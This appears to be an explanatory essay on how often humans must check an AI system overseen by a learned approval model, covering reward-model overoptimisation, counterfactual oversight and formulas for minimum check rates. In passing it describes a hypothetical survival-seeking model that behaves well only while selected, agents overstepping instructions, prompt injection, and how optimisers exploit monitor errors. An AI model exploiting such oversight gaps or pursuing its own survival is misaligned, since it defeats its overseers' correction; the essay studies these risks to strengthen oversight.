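# Adversarial errors in a learned model of human approval, and how often humans must check an AI system

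## What is being checked, and what counts as an error

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor what the system does and approve, correct or override its decisions. In the simplest arrangement, a person reviews every decision before it takes effect, which works when there are few decisions. When a system makes thousands a day, its operators have to let most of them through unread and need another way to tell which ones a person would have approved. Many use an *approval model*, which is trained to predict the rating a human would give a decision. The most common kind is the reward model, which developers fit to human judgements and then use to score an AI system's behaviour during training.

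People who rely on an approval model find its mistakes mainly by rating some decisions themselves. A *check* occurs when a human rates a decision and that rating is used to correct the approval model or the system. The *check rate*, p, is the probability that a given decision is checked.

For example, an AI purchasing agent for a large organisation might make 10,000 decisions a day about what to buy, from whom and at what price. An approval model scores every candidate purchase, and the agent makes the purchases that the model predicts the organisation's reviewers would approve. The reviewers can rate 100 decisions a day, so p is 1%. Whether 1% is enough depends on how many errors the approval model makes and on where they occur, which is much harder to know.

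### Why a model replaces the reviewer

The early work aimed to reduce the human time needed for feedback. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) judged it "prohibitively expensive" to have a human supply that reward directly. They instead asked people to compare pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, fitted a reward model to the answers, and trained the system to maximise the predicted reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach it a backflip.

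Careful judgement also takes far longer than the decision it concerns. Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student, said in a profile by Kumar (2016), *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, that a good evaluation might take several hours for a decision the machine made in one second. Even at six minutes each, 100 checks a day on the purchasing agent take reviewers ten hours, and 10,000 would take 1,000 hours.

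People who must approve everything also tend to stop reading. Users of Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall, but about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. An automated classifier, which judges whether to allow or block each action, stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers worked in an environment where nothing of theirs could break, so the classifier's advantage and the effect of fatigue may both be smaller among engineers working on their own systems. The company has since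 made the classifier the default on several of its plans, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

Users had been moving the same way on their own. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new Claude Code users let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that they had switched from approving each step to monitoring the agent more loosely.

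### The human in the counterfactual loop

Discussions of autonomous systems usually distinguish systems that run without supervision, systems that do what a human tells them to, and systems that a human watches and may override. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, an essay on the website Arbital, Christiano adds a fourth kind, a system that consults a human very rarely and otherwise does what it predicts the human would have told it to do.

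When the system needs human feedback on a decision, it flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a small probability; Christiano's example is 0.001%, or one decision in 100,000. The system consults a human, and supplies the relevant context, only if the coin comes up heads. Whether or not it consults anyone, it predicts what feedback the human would eventually give if the coin had come up heads, and uses that prediction to make the decision. The real rating, if there is one, can arrive long afterwards. At Christiano's rate, a human would check the purchasing agent once every ten days.

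A check of this kind therefore cannot block the decision being checked. If the agent is about to buy from a fraudulent supplier and the approval model predicts approval, the purchase goes ahead whether or not the coin comes up heads, and the rating can protect only later purchases. Because the agent does not wait for the rating, one person can oversee many machines, spend hours on a choice that took the machine seconds, or share the work with a group. Christiano even imagines a democracy in the loop. The arrangement also relies on the predictor being unable to predict the coin toss because, as Christiano notes in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, unpredictable selection makes the checked decisions representative of the rest.

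This approach is attractive because nobody has to write down every objection in advance. Christiano gives an example similar to the purchasing agent. A system that buys any asset whose expected price is higher tomorrow than today will sometimes buy one that the authorities then freeze, or one whose purchase is legally or ethically troublesome. A good predictor of human judgement would anticipate the complaint. Christiano argues that if the predictor is strong, any remaining failure is either a failure of prediction or one that a human overseer would also have allowed.

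He gives two reasons why the probability of consulting the human cannot fall to zero. One is that the system needs training data. A sophisticated system may need little, just as someone who has heard "please be careful with those boxes" can predict an objection to any plan to drop them. A weaker system may have to consult its overseer regularly, although many similar systems can share the results.

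Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) give this reason a mathematical form in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*. They study a system that attaches a confidence score to each decision. In their simplest method, an expert reviews every decision that scores below a threshold and spot-checks the others with probability γ. The threshold falls slightly when the expert finds an error below it and rises only when a spot check finds one above it. If γ were zero, the threshold could never rise, however many errors scored above it. Their guarantee is that the share of errors that escape review stays within (1/η + 1/γ)/n of its target, where η is the size of the threshold's adjustments and n is the expected number of errors. This margin grows without limit as γ approaches zero.

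The other reason is to keep the human in practice. Someone who steps in once a century may have forgotten what the job is. Christiano considers this a very weak requirement because it applies to each person, not each machine. One operator could oversee thousands of machines and review a few decisions a day. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, give grounds for taking the requirement more seriously. They build on the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge identified in 1983, which is that the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to intervene. They also collect recent evidence that people who rely on AI systems lose skill and vigilance. Much of that evidence concerns people who hand over their own work, so it may apply only partly to a reviewer who rates decisions all day. Both reasons appear in practical guidance such as *Risks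 and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which recommends keeping a proportion of decisions for humans to maintain their skills and supply training data.

### Average and adversarial errors

The *average error* of an approval model is the share of the system's ordinary decisions that the model gets wrong. An *adversarial error* is one that the analyst assumes will occur where it does the most harm, whether or not anything intends it.

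Suppose the purchasing agent's approval model is wrong about one decision in a thousand, which lets through ten bad purchases a day. The error rate is the same whether these are ten overpriced boxes of printer paper or the day's ten largest contracts. A hundred random checks a day will find a bad purchase about once every ten days, and over some months the reviewers will have a fair estimate of the error rate. They will know much less about the large contracts, since each has only a one in a hundred chance of being checked.

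Published error rates are averages in this sense. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier, "acting as a substitute for a human approver", wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. With only 52 cases, the second figure has a wide margin of error. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user's consent covered the action. Errors like these would be concentrated in sessions that contain something resembling approval, which an average error rate does not show.

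### What a guarantee promises, and when

Learning theorists state guarantees about a predictor's performance relative to a set of other predictors, called the *comparison class*. This class might contain every purchasing rule of a certain form, or every strategy that a living human could carry out. *Regret* is the gap between the predictor's total performance and that of the best predictor in the class.

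Christiano's *Online guarantees and AI control* contrasts two kinds of guarantee. Under a batch guarantee, a predictor that has seen enough training examples will, on average, do almost as well as the best fixed rival on new cases from the same distribution. Under an online guarantee, its total performance will be close to that of the best fixed rival on any sequence of cases. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) makes the same distinction between independent draws from one fixed distribution and data from a source that "may even be adversarial".

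A batch guarantee lapses as soon as the purchasing agent meets a new kind of supplier or a price shock, because data collected after training will normally differ from the training data. An online guarantee survives the change, and for prediction it is not especially expensive. The regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rivals, so doubling the class adds a fixed amount. (Where a learner must try an option to find out how good it is, as reinforcement learning often requires, regret can grow in direct proportion to the number of rivals.)

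An online guarantee limits the total shortfall but not when or where it occurs. Christiano gives an extreme example, a predictor that does as well as a human overall and far better than a human on some trivial detail. Its gains on the detail could offset completely wrong answers to the important questions, and its total would still satisfy the guarantee. A purchasing agent's approval model could likewise do superbly on stationery and fail on every large contract. Also requiring the predictor to beat simple modifications of itself, such as a human who consults it but uses ordinary judgement on important matters, would rule this out, but Christiano calls that repair unsatisfying.

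### Assuming the worst when nothing is hostile

In *Handling adversarial errors*, Christiano argues that however thorough the training, the data will miss some features of the domain, and nobody can predict when the learner will encounter them. He sees three possible responses: abandon supervised learning, understand it far more deeply, or build systems that can withstand a small number of errors at the worst moments. He is left with the third, because supervised learning works too well to give up and he doubts that the theory needed for the second is within reach, or even that the statements one would want to prove are true. His argument does not assume that anyone is trying to cause errors. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) similarly notes that online methods are often useful when the data are not fully adversarial but evolve in ways too difficult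 to model.

Christiano also finds the assumption useful as a diagnostic, because a scheme that breaks under adversarial errors often has a gap in its training data. He gives one of his own schemes as an example. An AI system has to say whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is even or odd. To rate the answer, the scheme asks the same question about each half of the range and rewards the original answer if all three are consistent. It then picks one half at random and repeats the procedure until it reaches a single number that a person can check by hand. A learner that never errs will answer everything correctly. But suppose the learner is wrong about whether 1 is prime. Its answer for the whole range is then wrong, yet every answer is consistent with the answers for its two halves. The random choices lead to the number 1 only once in 8,000 attempts, so almost all the feedback the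 scheme gathers fails to expose the error.

He does not treat this test as final, because some methods may fail it and still work well in practice. In such cases he advises either finding an assumption that rules out the particular failure or distrusting the system. That seems the right weight to give the test. An organisation that can show why its approval model's errors would not be concentrated in large contracts has less need to plan for the worst case, but not having seen such errors is poor evidence when only one decision in a hundred is checked.

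In two further cases, the errors would arrive at the worst time, though Christiano calls both "somewhat outlandish" and does not know whether anything like them could occur. The first arises because training keeps models that perform well. A model might perform well because it does the task reliably, or because it pursues its own survival and performing well is how it survives. The two kinds of model behave alike until the selection stops or another way to survive appears. The second involves a predictor that weights hypotheses by how well they have predicted the past. The hypothesis that the world is a computer simulation makes the same predictions as the ordinary one until the simulation ends, so past evidence hardly counts against it. A predictor that gave this hypothesis enough weight could act very strangely whenever it expected the simulation to end soon.

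Agents now also face human attackers. Anthropic lists prompt injection among the threats to Claude Code. In this attack, someone plants instructions in a file or web page, hoping the agent will follow them. A dishonest supplier could try the same on a product page, and would target the most valuable purchases.

Christiano's answer to his two strange cases is continued correction. Each time the simulation fails to end, the predictor should lower its confidence in that hypothesis. Each time the survival-seeking model misbehaves, training should shift toward a model that simply does the task. This limits the number of such episodes only while ratings keep coming, and only if the learner gave the right hypothesis a reasonable chance at the start, or the selection process could find the honest model at all. Christiano can offer no such limit for a system that trains for a month and then goes into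 use unchanged, since it may repeat one mistake indefinitely. The purchasing agent receives ratings on only 1% of its decisions, so it can make many bad purchases before a reviewer sees one, and the theory can count that whole run as a single mistake.

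## How an optimiser finds the errors, and what fresh human labels do about it

If the purchasing agent ignored scores when choosing purchases, it would encounter its approval model's errors only as often as they occur among ordinary purchases. But operators build such systems to find decisions that score well. Some systems generate many candidates and keep the one with the highest score. Others use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring decisions more common. Either process, called an *optimiser*, relies only on the score, so it favours decisions that the approval model overrates as readily as decisions that deserve their high scores.

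### Picking the best of many candidates

Suppose that one candidate purchase in 1,000 is bad but gets the highest possible score, perhaps because a fraudulent supplier's page closely resembles the pages of suppliers that reviewers have approved before. An agent that picks candidates at random makes a bad purchase 0.1% of the time. An agent that generates n candidates and buys the one with the highest score makes a bad purchase whenever at least one of the n is bad, which has probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. For 10,000 purchases a day, of which reviewers check 1% at random, this gives:

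| Candidates per purchase (n) | Share of purchases that are bad | Bad purchases a day | Bad purchases checked a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.1 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 159 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 952 | 9.5 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 6,323 | 63 |

The approval model is the same in every row, and so is its error rate on ordinary candidates.

The calculation assumes that the candidates are independent and that a bad one always wins. The result depends mainly on the second assumption. If the scores of bad candidates had the same distribution as those of good ones, the best of 1,000 would still be bad only 0.1% of the time. If the model instead gave one good candidate in 1,000 the lowest score, the agent would choose another good one and lose almost nothing. The important figure for an agent that searches is therefore the share of bad candidates with scores near the top.

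The last column matters for setting a check rate. Search makes the error more harmful but also easier to find, because with 100 candidates per purchase, reviewers come across the fraud nearly ten times a day instead of once every ten days.

### Why a low error rate does not limit the loss

Best-of-n search can raise the probability of any group of candidates by a factor of at most n, so with 16 candidates an error rate of 0.1% can become at most 1.6%. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. Over many updates, an agent can shift towards a kind of decision that it would almost never have tried at the start. An approval model could agree with human ratings on 99.9% of its training cases and still lead the agent to make only bad purchases, if it scored the remaining 0.1% highest. The batch guarantees of the previous section do not help, because the optimiser changes the distribution of decisions.

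Researchers usually measure this change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, in nats. It is zero when the optimised system chooses as the original did, and it grows as the system makes choices that the original would rarely have made. Choosing the best of n candidates gives a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms, which is about 1.8 nats for 16 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000.

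By the same measure, a low error rate gives little protection. Suppose the original system would have made a certain group of decisions with probability ε. To make only those decisions, the optimised system has to move at least log(1/ε) nats from the original, which is 6.9 nats if ε is one in 1,000 and 13.8 nats if it is one in a million. Making the errors a thousand times rarer in this example only doubles the distance the optimiser has to move. As long as some overrated decisions remain, a low average error on the training data does not limit regret unless something also limits the optimiser.

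### The first measurements

Goodhart's law is the idea that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how quickly this happens to reward models. Human ratings would have cost too much for so many measurements, so they replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. Gao and colleagues used 90,000 of those labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

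The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fitted the gold score:

- for best-of-n, R(d) = d(α − βd);
- for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The coefficient α describes how much optimising against the proxy improves the gold score at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors cancel that improvement. On the best-of-n curve, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and loses all its gain by twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The proxy score would rise steadily on both sides of the peak. In a real system, where people take the place of the gold model, only human ratings would show the decline.

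Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data with up to 1,000 candidates, then found that it predicted results with up to 60,000. Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so they withstood more optimisation. More labels also helped, but reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it performed better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

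Random noise alone cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both have bell-shaped distributions. Optimising the score then selects for quality and noise in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, true quality rises half as fast as the proxy score, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

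The researchers did not expect their results to cover systems that actively manipulate the reward model, because their language models were too weak to do so. They advised caution in extrapolating. Four years later, systems are far more capable, and the fitted coefficients are mostly of historical interest. The experiment also left out another source of error, since a gold model cannot show where human ratings differ from what people actually want.

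### How far a fixed set of labels goes

Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how the curve depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, each possible answer has an independent true quality drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction q of all answers is relevant to any given request. If the developers have L comparisons, chosen without advance knowledge of quality, the average gain over the original system is at most

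σ√(2 · min{d², log(1 + 2qL)}).

The bound depends partly on the number of labels because L comparisons involve at most 2L different answers, and the labels carry no information about any others. A system can do no better than find the best relevant answer among those 2L, and the maximum of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Past a certain point, more optimisation adds nothing without more labels. The amount of optimisation worth doing, measured in nats, therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of labels.

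To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score each proxy could reach on 128 new requests when choosing among up to 8,192 answers to each. With noise-free labels, the square root of the logarithm explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, a straight line explained only 57%, but the plain logarithm fitted almost as well as its square root, so the flattening is better established than the exact formula.

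Extra labels raise the ceiling slowly. Leaving aside the constants in the formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 40%. Doubling the ceiling reached with 600 comparisons would take 600 to the fourth power, or about 130 billion comparisons.

Two of the theory's assumptions matter for an approval model. The first is that the qualities of different answers are independent, so the label on one answer gives no information about similar answers, whereas real reward models are useful largely because they generalise. The second is that the proxy makes the best possible estimate from the labels, so an answer that no comparison covers gets the average score. Under this second assumption, too much optimisation is wasteful but never lowers the gold score, which can fall only if the model gives high scores to decisions it has little evidence about, as Gao and colleagues' proxies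 did.

In this study, Aouad and colleagues also fixed the comparisons before optimisation began. They have not tested their rule with human labels, and they leave to future work the case where developers choose new comparisons in response to what the system does. A programme of checks falls into that case, since reviewers rate the decisions that the optimised agent makes.

### Labels gathered before training and during it

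The experiments in the previous section that taught a simulated robot to do a backflip included an early test of this difference. Christiano and colleagues compared their usual method of gathering labels throughout training with a version that gathered them all at the beginning. They simulated the labels from each task's true score, using 700 labels for the robotics tasks and between 5,000 and 5,500 for the Atari games. Early labels alone gave poor results. In the tennis-like game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves. As the agent improved, it reached situations that the early clips did not show, and the reward model had learned only part of what mattered.

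Their usual method collected labels more often early in training. In the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons were of the untrained agent's behaviour. After T frames of training, the labelling rate was proportional to 2 million/(T + 2 million), so it had halved after 2 million frames and fallen to a tenth of its initial value after 18 million. On such a schedule, the total number of labels grows only logarithmically with the length of training. This suits an agent whose behaviour settles down as it learns. A purchasing agent faces new suppliers and prices for as long as it runs, so its operators have less reason to let the check rate fall like this.

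Timing also caused trouble with human labels, because contractors worked at uneven rates, which could concentrate the labels in a narrow range of situations. Christiano and colleagues attribute one robotics run's irregular progress to a single contractor who didn't follow the labelling schedule.

Developers of language models later adopted a regular cycle. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected crowdworkers' preferences on newly trained models and used them to train the next reward model. They wanted more examples of very good answers, because a reward model trained on few of them has difficulty identifying the best. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), they typically repeated the cycle every week, as did the developers of Meta's Llama 2, who also kept 1.5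 million older comparisons in the training data throughout. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the models trained this way to those trained only on the original data. Their ratings also did not match the reward models' predictions of how much each model had improved, which the reward models' scores alone could not have revealed.

Gao and colleagues' curve gives a rough estimate of what such a cycle should achieve. Suppose developers divide a total distance d into r equal rounds and train a new reward model at the start of each. If every round follows the same curve, each contributes (d/r)(α − β log(d/r)), and the total is

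d(α − β log d + β log r).

Renewal therefore adds βd log r, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. Renewal does nothing about the errors that α reflects, such as random noise. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test these assumptions.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), ran the cycle in a controlled setting. They trained a small language model of 410 million parameters over four rounds. In each round, a gold model of 7 billion parameters labelled answers to 1,000 instructions, a new proxy of 70 million parameters learned from the labels, and the language model trained against the proxy for 6,000 steps. They ran most versions of the experiment eight times with different random seeds.

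In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond a divergence of about 200 nats and fell below that of the original system. By the fourth round, every version that restarted from the original language model kept a positive gold score even at high divergence. For most methods, the gains shrank after the third round, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every design.

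The best results came from training each new reward model on all the labels collected so far. By the fourth round, that model had labels for 4,000 instructions, while a model trained only on the latest batch had labels for 1,000, so much of the advantage may come from having more data. But models trained only on the latest batch also did much better in the fourth round than in the first, with the same number of labels. Fresh labels therefore seem to help even without an increase in their number, because they cover what the system currently does.

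The language model's starting point in each round mattered even more. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest version, the model overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds despite newer labels and a newer reward model. Starting from a blend of the old and new versions gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs did not recover.

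Correcting the approval model is therefore only part of the repair. An agent that picks the best of n candidates uses the corrected scores in its next choice. An agent trained by reinforcement learning has already learned from the old, incorrect scores and may keep making the same bad purchases until someone retrains it or restores an earlier version.

Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, because averages can hide differences among the highest-scoring answers. The two distributions became more alike at first, as the language model's answers approached those in the labelled data, then diverged as its answers went beyond that data. This happened in all four rounds, though fastest in the first. Each batch of labels made the proxy more accurate on the kinds of answers the model was giving at the time, but further optimisation led the model to give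 different kinds.

### Whether poor robustness only means more labels

Researchers disagree about how serious this pattern is. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, FAR.AI (2023) argues that many plans for making AI systems safe depend on "helper" models, such as a reward model, to train or check a main system. If the main system does better by exploiting a helper's weaknesses, training will lead it to do so. FAR.AI rates this risk as high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward model, where training directly rewards higher scores from the helper, and lower for systems that only imitate human examples. It accepts that fresh human feedback can reduce the problem, but sees a significant risk that the main system will find new weaknesses faster than people can correct them.

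FAR.AI's best evidence that strong models can have exploitable weaknesses comes from the board game Go. Researchers used less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human, to train an opponent to beat it. The opponent won 97% of its games, and the same approach worked against two other strong programs. FAR.AI expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit, since they train to beat opponents and search many moves ahead. Image classifiers have the same problem. With one leading defence, the share of images on which the classifier's answer was provably safe from interference fell from 78% to 55% when the permitted change to each image tripled, although people still could not see the change.

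These results concern models that stayed fixed while someone searched for their weaknesses. They show what could happen to an approval model between corrections, but they are weaker evidence about a model that receives new ratings during the search.

The main reply to FAR.AI starts from that difference. If a system finds a weakness in its reward model, the resulting decisions appear among those that people rate, and the ratings correct the weakness. On this view, the reward model only has to be right about the decisions that the current system is likely to make, and only until the next batch of labels. A less robust reward model would need more labels but cause no other problem. Its proponents add that larger models tend to learn more from each label, and that companies have strong commercial reasons to fix a reward model that produces useless answers.

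Several of the experiments support this. Christiano and colleagues gathered labels during training, and with only 700 of them, their agents did nearly as well on every robotics task as agents trained on the true score. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models generally improved faster with more data. Wolf and colleagues' reward models became more accurate with each round.

Training a system directly on human preferences, with no separate reward model to exploit, helps less than some defenders of the reply suggest. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained language models this way and used GPT-4's judgements of their answers to measure quality. The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also described these results well. Models with less capacity relied more heavily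 on simple features such as the length of an answer, and correcting for length did not cure the overoptimisation. A system can evidently learn the errors in a set of preferences without a separate reward model.

People who share FAR.AI's concern can agree that poor robustness means more labels are needed, but still ask how many more. Suppose that fraudulent product pages vary in ten yes-or-no features and that every combination deceives the approval model. A model that learns from each rating which feature was suspicious might need about ten corrections. A model that learns only to avoid pages exactly like the one a reviewer rated might need 1,024, one for every combination. Both would eventually become reliable, but the second might require more human time than any organisation would provide. FAR.AI notes that language models remained exploitable even after substantial training on examples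 designed to fool them, which suggests that corrections do not always carry over to similar cases. Wolf and colleagues found small remaining errors after four rounds, which are too few to distinguish slow improvement from a permanent limit.

The number of labels needed may also depend on the task. Training a language model to follow instructions mostly draws out abilities it already has, and may take little feedback. Teaching a system to do something better than any human example it has seen is likely to take much longer, which gives the optimiser more time to find errors. Success at training models to follow instructions is therefore weak evidence about training them to outperform human examples.

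Whichever side is right about the numbers, the reply depends on labels arriving in time. The amount of optimisation between batches of labels matters, and during training the developers can control it by pausing until the ratings come in. Wolf and colleagues' first round shows the risk of waiting too long, since its 6,000 steps were enough to push the gold score below its starting point. One remedy is to train the system, collect ratings of what it does, return it to its earlier state, and train it again with the corrected reward model. Wolf and colleagues use a simple form of this, restarting from the original each time. Restarting takes more computing power and gives up some of the gains from continued training, but the system does not carry its mistakes into the next round.

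The labels also have to be right, at least on the decisions that matter. Random mistakes seem to increase the number of labels needed, but the method still works. On most of Christiano and colleagues' Atari games, human feedback did about as well as simulated feedback or slightly worse, and often matched simulated feedback that used 40% fewer labels. Mistakes that follow a pattern are more dangerous. If the fraudulent page deceives the reviewers as well as the approval model, each check confirms the error, and further optimisation makes it more common.

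Finally, the organisation has to be able to tolerate the errors that happen before the correction. In a training run this is usually easy, because the bad answers go to paid raters and no one acts on them. The worst likely outcome is a useless model that moves from one exploit to another. But the purchasing agent's purchases take effect whether or not anyone checks them. With random checks at a rate of 1%, it makes an average of 100 bad purchases by the time a reviewer sees one, however many candidates it considers. More candidates only shorten the time this takes, from ten days to about two and a half hours with 100 candidates per purchase. If the approval model needs ten such corrections, the organisation should expect about 1,000 bad purchases, and if it needs 1,024, about 100,000.

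## Calculating the lowest rate of random checks

At a check rate of 1%, each error leads to an average of 100 bad purchases by the purchasing agent. An organisation can also work backwards from the number of bad decisions it is willing to accept to the lowest check rate that should keep it within that number. To do this, it needs to know how many corrections the approval model will need and how soon each one takes effect.

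### The basic limit

Suppose that reviewers check each decision with probability p, and that an error in the approval model persists until they check one of the bad decisions it causes. The chance that the first n bad decisions all escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. Adding up these chances for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives the average number of bad decisions, including the one that a reviewer finally rates:

1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p.

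If a learner receives feedback on a random 1% of its decisions, it will make an average of 99 bad decisions before one gets a negative rating. Christiano counts all of these together as "one" mistake, so ten mistakes mean 1,000 bad decisions on average. He considers this the biggest reason to keep a significant probability of oversight.

The ten in this example is the *correction count*, M, the largest number of corrected mistakes that a learner needs before it behaves well. The result holds even if the errors do not arrive one at a time. Reviewers check each bad decision with probability p, whatever happened before it, so the expected number they check is p times the expected total. They can never check more than M bad decisions, because the learner makes no more mistakes after M corrections, so the expected total is at most M/p. An attacker who chooses which errors to exploit, and in what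 order, cannot raise the expected total above this limit unless they can predict which decisions will be checked.

An organisation that will accept B bad decisions in total therefore needs

p ≥ M/B.

If the purchasing agent's approval model needs ten corrections and the organisation will accept 5,000 bad purchases, the minimum rate of random checks is 0.2%, or 20 checks a day.

Learning theorists call M a mistake bound. In *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020), an algorithm learns a class of rules with mistake bound M if it makes at most M wrong predictions on any sequence of cases for which some rule in the class labels every case correctly. Suppose that one of 1,024 possible rules matches the reviewers' judgement exactly, and that the approval model always makes the prediction that most of the rules not yet ruled out would make. Each corrected mistake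 rules out at least half of the remaining rules, so after ten corrections only the right one is left.

Nick Littlestone proved in the 1980s that the smallest achievable mistake bound equals what is now called the Littlestone dimension. This is the depth of the deepest complete tree of yes-or-no cases in which every path of answers agrees with some rule in the class. An adversary can lead the learner down this tree and declare each prediction wrong, and some rule will still fit all the answers.

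In these formulas, p is the probability that a bad decision leads to a correction, which can be far lower than the share of decisions that receive some kind of check. Christiano's prime-counting scheme checked every answer, but p was only one in 8,000, so a learner that needed only one correction would make 8,000 errors on average.

### When corrections take time

A rating may wait in a queue, and engineers may retrain the approval model only once a day. The *delay*, k, is the number of decisions that the system makes between a check and the moment its correction takes effect. The *trigger share*, s, is the fraction of all decisions in which the error shows itself. During the delay the error causes about s·k more bad decisions, so each mistake costs about 1/p + s·k in total. To keep M mistakes within a budget of B bad decisions, the organisation needs

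p ≥ 1/(B/M − s·k).

With M = 10 and B = 5,000, the purchasing agent can afford 500 bad purchases per mistake. If corrections take a day to arrive, k is 10,000, and the minimum depends heavily on the trigger share:

| Trigger share (s) | Bad purchases during the delay | Bad purchases affordable before the check | Lowest check rate | Checks a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 490 | 0.204% | 21 |
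| 1% | 100 | 400 | 0.25% | 25 |
| 3% | 300 | 200 | 0.5% | 50 |
| 4% | 400 | 100 | 1% | 100 |
| 4.9% | 490 | 10 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 5% | 500 | 0 | none | none is enough |

At a trigger share of 5%, bad purchases would exceed the budget even if reviewers rated all 10,000 purchases a day. Each mistake would lead to one bad purchase before the check and 500 after it, for a total of 5,010 across ten mistakes. Only faster correction can bring the total within the budget. If the engineers cut the delay to 5,000 decisions, 40 checks a day are enough, and 23 are enough if they cut it to 1,000, which is about two and a half hours of purchasing.

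A system that searches more candidates needs faster corrections. In the earlier example, the agent bought from the fraudulent supplier in 1.6% of purchases when it chose the best of 16 candidates, and in 9.5% when it chose the best of 100. With a day's delay, choosing from 16 candidates requires 30 checks a day. Choosing from 100 leads to 952 bad purchases during the delay alone, so no check rate is enough unless the delay is shorter than about 5,250 decisions.

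For low-stakes settings, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses a bound that includes the same delay and a cap on the harm from any one decision.

### Errors that rarely show themselves

Without delay, an error causes an average of 1/p bad purchases by the time a check finds it, whatever its trigger share s. At a check rate of 1%, an error that affects one purchase in 100 and an error that affects one in 10,000 both cause 100 bad purchases. But the rarer error takes longer to find, because the expected wait is 1/(p·s) decisions. It lasts about a million decisions, or 100 days, compared with about 10,000 decisions, or one day, for the common error.

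During that time, the reviewers' records show little sign of trouble. After 30 days there is a 74% chance that nobody has checked a purchase affected by the rare error, and after 100 days the chance is still 37%. It takes 299 days for the chance to fall below 5%. Correcting ten such errors one after another would take nearly three years. Few organisations would keep the same agent and approval model for that long. A new version may remove the error before anyone notices it, or it may introduce another.

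The formula also gives every bad decision the same weight. If the error that occurs once a day affects the day's largest contract, 100 bad decisions may be far more than the organisation can bear. The organisation can set a separate limit on bad decisions for large contracts. If it would accept only five from a single error, it needs to check 20% of large contracts, or two a day if it signs ten. Directing checks to suspicious decisions can further shorten the wait before the error is caught.

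### Allowing for bad luck

The figure of 1/p is an average, and individual errors vary widely around it. At a check rate of 1%, half of all errors are found within 69 bad decisions, but 37% cause more than 100, and 5% cause about 300 or more.

An organisation may want to limit the chance of a long run. To have at most a probability δ of more than n bad decisions from one error, it needs (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ δ, which gives

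p ≥ 1 − δ^(1/n), or approximately ln(1/δ)/n.

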